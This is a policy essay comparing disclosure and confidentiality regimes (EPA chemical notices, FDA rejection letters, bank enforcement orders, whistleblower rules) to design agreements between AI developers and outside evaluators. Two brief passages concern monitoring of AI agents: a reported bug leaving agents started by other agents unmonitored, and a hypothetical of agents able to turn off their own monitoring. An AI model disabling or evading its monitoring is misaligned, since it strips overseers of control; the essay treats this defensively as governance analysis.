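American companies must notify the EPA before they manufacture a new chemical, and can mark information in the notice as confidential. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported in 2005 that about 95 percent of these notices contained at least one confidentiality claim. The EPA suspected that some claims were unwarranted but lacked the staff to check them widely. It challenged about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of those. The EPA had picked claims that already looked doubtful, so the withdrawals do not show that nearly all claims were unjustified.

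Until 1982, the EPA required companies to justify confidentiality claims about new chemicals when they made them. *Worse than we thought* (Denison, 2010) summarizes a 1992 study that the agency commissioned. The study found that about 70 percent of notices for new chemicals kept the chemical's identity secret from 1979 to 1982, and 92 percent did so by 1990. Denison worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigned against this secrecy, and blamed the change in policy for part of the increase. Confidentiality claims also became more common in notices that warn of substantial risks, rising from 15–18 percent of those notices in 1983–85 to 48 percent in 1990. Companies may therefore have been learning that claims had no consequences, whatever the rule on justification.

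One company asked the EPA to hide its name and the name of a chemical that had caused a "highly unusual" health effect. It said it wanted to avoid unnecessary concern until it had done more research. This was a reason to fear publicity, but it did not show that the information was a trade secret.

Companies behaved very differently under another American program, the Toxics Release Inventory, which collects reports on toxic chemical releases. The 1992 study attributed the difference to five rules.

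| | New-chemical notices in the late 1980s | Toxics Release Inventory in 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Justification when making a claim | Not required | Required |
| Certification by a senior official | Not required | Required |
| Penalty for a false claim | None | Civil and criminal |
| What a company may claim | Almost anything | A few types of information |
| What the public can see | Often not even that a company had made a claim | Which items the company withheld |
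| Confidentiality claims | In more than 90 percent of notices | 23 in more than 70,000 forms |

The rules probably do not explain the whole gap, because a company has more to lose by naming an invention that rivals have not seen than by reporting the release of a well-known chemical. But the gap is so large that this difference probably does not explain all of it either.

Congress brought back early justification in 2016. The EPA must now review most claims about the identity of chemicals on the market and at least a quarter of other claims that need justification, all within 90 days. In the second group, staff check every fourth submission. National Law Review's *EPA Publishes TSCA CBI Review Statistics* shows that by June 2019 the agency had fully approved claims in 523 cases and fully denied them in five. By April 2025, according to EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*, it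 had made 10,693 final decisions: 61 percent full approvals, 28 percent full denials and 11 percent a mixture. Companies had withdrawn all their claims in another 573 cases.

These figures show that routine review catches many claims that would once have gone unchallenged. They do not include the reasons for the denials, and some denials may reflect poor paperwork. Review is also slow. The EPA listed 17,364 cases as still in progress, but the size of the backlog is uncertain because the agency's categories add up to more than its stated total.

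In 2019, the SEC stopped requiring companies to get its approval before redacting confidential terms from the important contracts they must publish. Companies can now remove terms that they consider immaterial and normally keep private, and SEC staff can ask for the full version afterwards. This saves time, but it relies on staff choosing the right contracts to check. California's AI law also lets developers redact without prior approval, although they must give their reasons in the published document as far as secrecy allows.

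Under the chemicals program, EPA employees could go to prison for revealing information that a company had marked as confidential, even if it did not qualify for protection, while the company risked nothing by marking it. Similarly, an evaluator that breaks a non-disclosure agreement can be sued, while a developer that marks everything as secret usually faces no penalty.

A developer in a voluntary evaluation could reasonably object that it will share fewer documents if it has to defend every label, since its lawyers could save work by leaving a document out. The American programs provide no evidence on this, because companies have to submit the forms. To reduce the work, the agreement could require a one-line reason for each label and a full justification only for a random sample. If many labels in the sample turn out to be unjustified, the developer would have to review the rest.

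### Penalties for false and incomplete answers

Checking labels does not help if the developer never hands over the document. In the United States, it is a crime to lie to a federal agency about an important fact or to use a scheme to conceal one. Bank employees can also go to prison for obstructing an examination or falsifying records to deceive examiners. Lies are easier to prosecute under these laws than omissions, because for an omission prosecutors normally have to show that the person had a duty to disclose the missing fact.

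Drug regulators can take away the benefit of cheating. Under a 1991 policy, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop reviewing a company's applications if it finds a pattern of unreliable data. In 2009, it stopped reviewing applications that relied on data from one of the Indian drugmaker Ranbaxy's factories. In 2013, the company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to charges that included making false statements to the FDA, and agreed to pay $500 million. A former employee, Dinesh Thakur, had reported the fabricated data.

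The FDA does not always punish an omission. In 2019, AveXis, a subsidiary of Novartis, learned that someone had manipulated data from animal tests of its gene therapy Zolgensma. It did not tell the FDA until about a month after the agency had approved the treatment. The FDA publicly criticized the delay and mentioned possible criminal penalties, but it closed the matter in 2020 without imposing any, having concluded that the data did not change its view of the treatment's safety or benefits. The decision is understandable, but a company in the same position might now expect no penalty for waiting.

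AI laws set very different penalties for false or misleading information. California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Large developers can be liable for up to $1 million per violation. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a company that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The fine can be up to 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

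In the worked example, a $1 million fine would not persuade the developer to disclose a result that would cost it $12 million, even if the state were certain to find out. The maximum European fine for a company with $10 billion in turnover would be $300 million, so a 4 percent chance of paying it would be enough. The chance would have to be at least 10 percent to outweigh the $30 million expected cost of a delay. These percentages assume that regulators would impose the maximum, which they seldom do.

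Severe penalties might scare developers into answering only through lawyers. The studies of environmental audits give some evidence against this, since companies disclosed more when inspections were combined with immunity, but they don't show what would happen with heavy penalties and no immunity. Punishing honest mistakes would be especially unwise. Anthropic corrected its first answer to METR about pressure on its model's reasoning after investigating further. A company that expected a fine for its first answer would have had less reason to keep investigating.

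Developers should face a penalty for knowing or reckless omissions unless they promptly correct them. Private evaluators cannot fine anyone, but they could borrow the FDA's method. Their agreement with a developer could let them suspend a published conclusion if they discover that the developer withheld important evidence. The suspension would last until someone independent had checked the developer's other answers.

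### What companies said about their rejected drugs

A company can be frank with a regulator in private and then tell the public something else. When the FDA decides not to approve a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter that explains why. For decades it generally kept these letters secret, so investors and patients had to rely on the company's announcement.

Peter Lurie and five colleagues at the FDA compared the letters with the announcements in a 2015 study in the medical journal BMJ. They took 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013, divided them into 687 separate criticisms, and looked for each one in the company's press release. Gaffney (2015), in *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*, gives the main results:

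| What the FDA told the company | Number in the letters | Number in the press releases |
|---|---|---|
| All criticisms | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Criticisms about whether the drug worked | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Criticisms about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| A new clinical trial was needed | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| More treated patients had died | 7 | 1 (14%) |

Companies issued no press release for 11 of the 61 FDA letters, and another 13 releases matched nothing in the corresponding letter, according to The Rheumatologist. The public therefore learned none of the FDA's reasons in those 24 cases. *The many problems of the research enterprise* (Doshi, 2015) noted that no company released the letter itself.

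The 14 percent figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a short press release cannot include every technical criticism. Companies mentioned most of the demands for new trials, which investors would consider especially important. Leaving out the deaths is much harder to defend. The researchers had an interest in the result, because they worked for an agency that had proposed in 2010 to publish the letters. However, anyone with the letters and the press releases could repeat the comparison.

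Companies were even less open about refuse-to-file letters, which the FDA sends when it refuses to begin reviewing an application. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that companies had disclosed only 16 of 103 such letters, and 35 of the 644 reasons in them.

These studies measure what companies told the public, so they cannot show whether secrecy made companies more honest with the FDA. They do show that a confidential review gives outsiders little protection if the company writes the only public account of it. An AI developer could similarly announce that outside experts had tested its model without mentioning that those experts had advised against releasing it.

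### Publishing the letters

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters from 2020 to 2024, all for products it had since approved. In September it released 89 more, for pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to publish future letters promptly. It said it would redact trade secrets and confidential commercial information but not company names. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) warned companies that investors and courts can now compare their statements with the FDA's letters.

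Some direct testimony after the change suggests that publication discourages candor. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, told an industry conference in June 2026 that she was already seeing "a lot of retrenchment" from open discussion between companies and the FDA. According to Eglovitch (2026) in *Expert*, Temkin said companies were more worried about what would appear in their meeting minutes. She also asked what would stop the FDA from publishing other parts of an application if it could publish the letters so suddenly.

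This is one lawyer's impression, and Temkin had argued at the same event that the policy was illegal. The impression is still useful because it identifies what companies became cautious about. They have to give the FDA data to get a drug approved, so they cannot easily withhold a failed trial, but they can be less open in informal conversations, where they might otherwise raise a problem early. A rule that clearly protected those conversations might preserve more candor than one that left companies guessing what the agency would publish next.

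An unnamed drug company also challenged the FDA's process in April 2026, petitioning the agency for notice and a chance to respond before publication. The FDA then stopped releasing letters, but it posted 14 new ones in July, days after confirming the pause, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*. The agency has also proposed a rule and asked Congress for explicit authority to publish.

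The European Medicines Agency addresses much of the company's complaint by asking companies to justify each proposed redaction and then making the decision itself. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) describes a proposal for the FDA to do the same, with a fixed deadline for publication and a short neutral summary whenever redactions make a letter unreadable.

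An AI evaluator could publish its conclusion and the developer's response while keeping drafts, interviews and early warnings private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that developers publish which recommendations they will adopt, by when, and why they reject any others. It also considers an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings but not an announcement of the evaluation's purpose and dates. Readers would at least know that an evaluation had taken place, which METR's silent exit did not guarantee, but they might take the announcement to mean the developer had passed.

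### When bank regulators had to publish their orders

American bank regulators can order a bank to correct dangerous practices, for example by raising more capital. They kept these orders secret until 1989, when Congress required publication. Banks had strongly opposed publication. *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019) reports that when a regulator proposed it in 1985, only 57 of the 768 comment letters it received were in favor.

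Kleymenova and Tomy (2021), in *Observing Enforcement*, studied what changed when the orders were no longer secret. They could not get most of the secret orders from the regulators, so they used public notices from after 1989 that ended old orders and showed when they had begun. This method misses secret orders that ended before the law changed, so they compared only the last few years of secrecy with the period after it, reasoning that orders usually last two to four years.

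Publication led the regulators to issue more orders and act sooner, particularly in counties with more newspapers, where they intervened 31 percent faster than before, according to Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*. This fits the bank examiners' complaint, mentioned earlier, that fear of being wrong can delay a downgrade. A regulator whose orders are public also has to worry about seeming to do nothing.

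But the orders grew 46 percent longer, contained more standard wording, and required another 5.5 years of education to understand. Regulators also relied more on facts outsiders could already see, such as a bank's bad loans. They may have wanted decisions they could defend in public, or banks may have told them less in private. The study did not measure how openly banks spoke to examiners, so it does not settle whether publication makes weak banks more guarded, as Prescott's model predicts.

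The effects on banks were mixed. Banks under a public order improved their capital and the quality of their loans, but depositors withdrew money. Banks with public orders were 36 to 45 percent more likely to fail than banks with secret ones, and they failed nearly nine months earlier. Some of those banks may have failed unnecessarily, while others may have been hopeless and closed before they lost more money. The law changed during a severe crisis in the savings industry. Kleymenova and Tomy's main results held when they checked for the crisis's influence, but such checks cannot remove every effect of a crisis.

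Publishing a warning about an AI developer is less likely to cause the failure it predicts than publishing one about a bank, because AI developers have no depositors who can withdraw their money within a week. The effect of publication on the people writing the reports seems more likely to carry over to AI, so evaluators who must publish may act sooner but write more cautiously. They could reduce this caution by sending the developer a frank technical report and publishing a shorter one that answers a fixed set of questions in plain language.

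### Rights to report that no agreement can remove

Ranbaxy's fabricated data came to light because an employee reported it. A confidentiality agreement can prevent such reports even if nobody enforces it. In July 2024, whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that OpenAI's employee agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to SEC rewards for tips. OpenAI replied that its policies safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures. That May, it had dropped terms under which departing employees could lose vested equity if they refused to promise not to criticize the company.

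An SEC rule prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to report a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not have to show that the agreement silenced anyone. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form that threatened employees with discipline if they discussed internal investigations without the legal department's permission, even though the SEC knew of no employee whom the form had stopped from reporting.

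This rule covers securities violations, but a dangerous AI model may not involve one. Other laws cover some of the remaining cases. A 2016 federal law lets anyone reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. However, it covers only a developer's own employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, so it does not protect outside evaluators.

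The evaluator's agreement should therefore contain its own exception. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends protecting individual evaluators from retaliation by the developer and by their own organization, which may fear losing its access. A clause could read: "Nothing in this agreement prevents anyone from reporting a suspected violation of law or a serious danger to public safety to a competent authority, or requires them to tell the developer first." The last few words are necessary because agreements often require evaluators to notify the developer before disclosing anything to a government, which makes sense for a subpoena but could expose a whistleblower.

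The exception may make some people less open. The GovAI researchers acknowledge that it could increase developers' legal risk and that defining which concerns it should cover is hard. They also expect employees might censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions elsewhere. It is somewhat reassuring that pilots keep using NASA's aviation program even though it passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities. Pilots know exactly which reports lose their protection, so an AI exception should be similarly narrow and clear. It would permit reporting a concern to an authority that can keep secrets, but not publishing it online.

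### Where an evaluator can take an unresolved concern

Whistleblowing places the burden on one person, who may lose a career over it. An escalation procedure makes it part of the evaluator's job to take a serious concern to someone with more authority. GovAI's researchers compare four options:

| Who receives the concern | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the team under review | Easy for the developer to accept | Nobody has to act |
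| A named senior employee responsible for safety | One person must answer for the response | That person may play down costly problems |
| The board or another oversight body | Can overrule management | May lack independence or power |
| A government body | Can investigate and require changes | May discourage developers from taking part |

They recommend the second and third options now, and the fourth as a later backstop for cases in which the company's own procedures fail.

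A developer that wants to fix a problem may not need any procedure. During its 2026 assessment of Anthropic's monitoring, METR found a bug that left some AI agents unmonitored when another agent had started them, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. METR's public report did not describe what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to fix it.

Silicon Valley Bank shows what can go wrong when an examiner's repeated warnings reach only a company's managers. Supervisors warned the bank's management several times in 2022, but the public learned of the problems only days before the bank collapsed. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability*, Mehran and Spatt contrast this with Deutsche Bank, where two senior employees said a whistleblower's attempt to alert investors had prompted the bank to raise capital. They use these cases to argue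 for publication. The Silicon Valley Bank case also supports a deadline for action, since supervisors already had the legal power to do more than repeat their warnings.

An agreement could set such deadlines in advance. For example, if an evaluator finds that AI agents can turn off their own monitoring, the senior safety employee might have five days to respond and the board another ten. If the danger remained, the evaluator would send a largely unredacted report to a named government body. The parties should name a body that tests models rather than one that punishes companies, or the developer will also want a limit on how that body can use the report.

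GovAI's researchers acknowledge that developers may refuse these terms while evaluations remain voluntary. This objection is plausible but untested, because no developer has yet had to choose between accepting government escalation and giving up an evaluation. A law that applied to every leading developer would remove that choice and any advantage a company could gain by holding out for weaker terms.

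### Secrecy with an end date

Many secrets lose their value over time, but someone has to check whether they have. Chemical companies told GAO in 2005 that they could accept a requirement to renew their confidentiality claims if it applied only after five years or more. The 2016 law gave most claims a life of ten years. The first claims began to expire in June 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*. The EPA planned to publish lists of expiring claims and notify the companies, which can apply for an extension if they still need one.

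The expiry date means that a company that wants to keep information secret for longer has to ask for an extension. Previously, information stayed confidential indefinitely unless the company chose to release it or the EPA found time to challenge the claim. It is too early to know how many companies will ask for extensions, or whether the expiry date has changed what they submit.

Ten years would be too long for most AI research, because training methods can become outdated much sooner. An agreement could set a different delay for each kind of information. A description of a security weakness might become public 90 days after the developer fixes it, an account of an incident after six months, and evidence about the pace of research after two years. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence about its pace of research from METR's October 2026 assessment because it could help rivals. In two years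 it will probably help them less, but other researchers could still use it to check METR's judgement.

Developers might write less in their internal records if they knew outsiders would eventually read them, just as bank regulators used more boilerplate in their orders once those were made public. But companies were more willing to start the process of selling shares when they could file confidentially at first, even though they had to publish the documents before the sale. Delaying publication seems to reassure companies that mainly fear competition, but it does much less for those that fear lawsuits, because plaintiffs can often wait for the documents to come out.

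The evaluator should keep the full report until the release date. If the developer insists on holding the only copy, the evaluator could publish a hash of it to expose any later edits.
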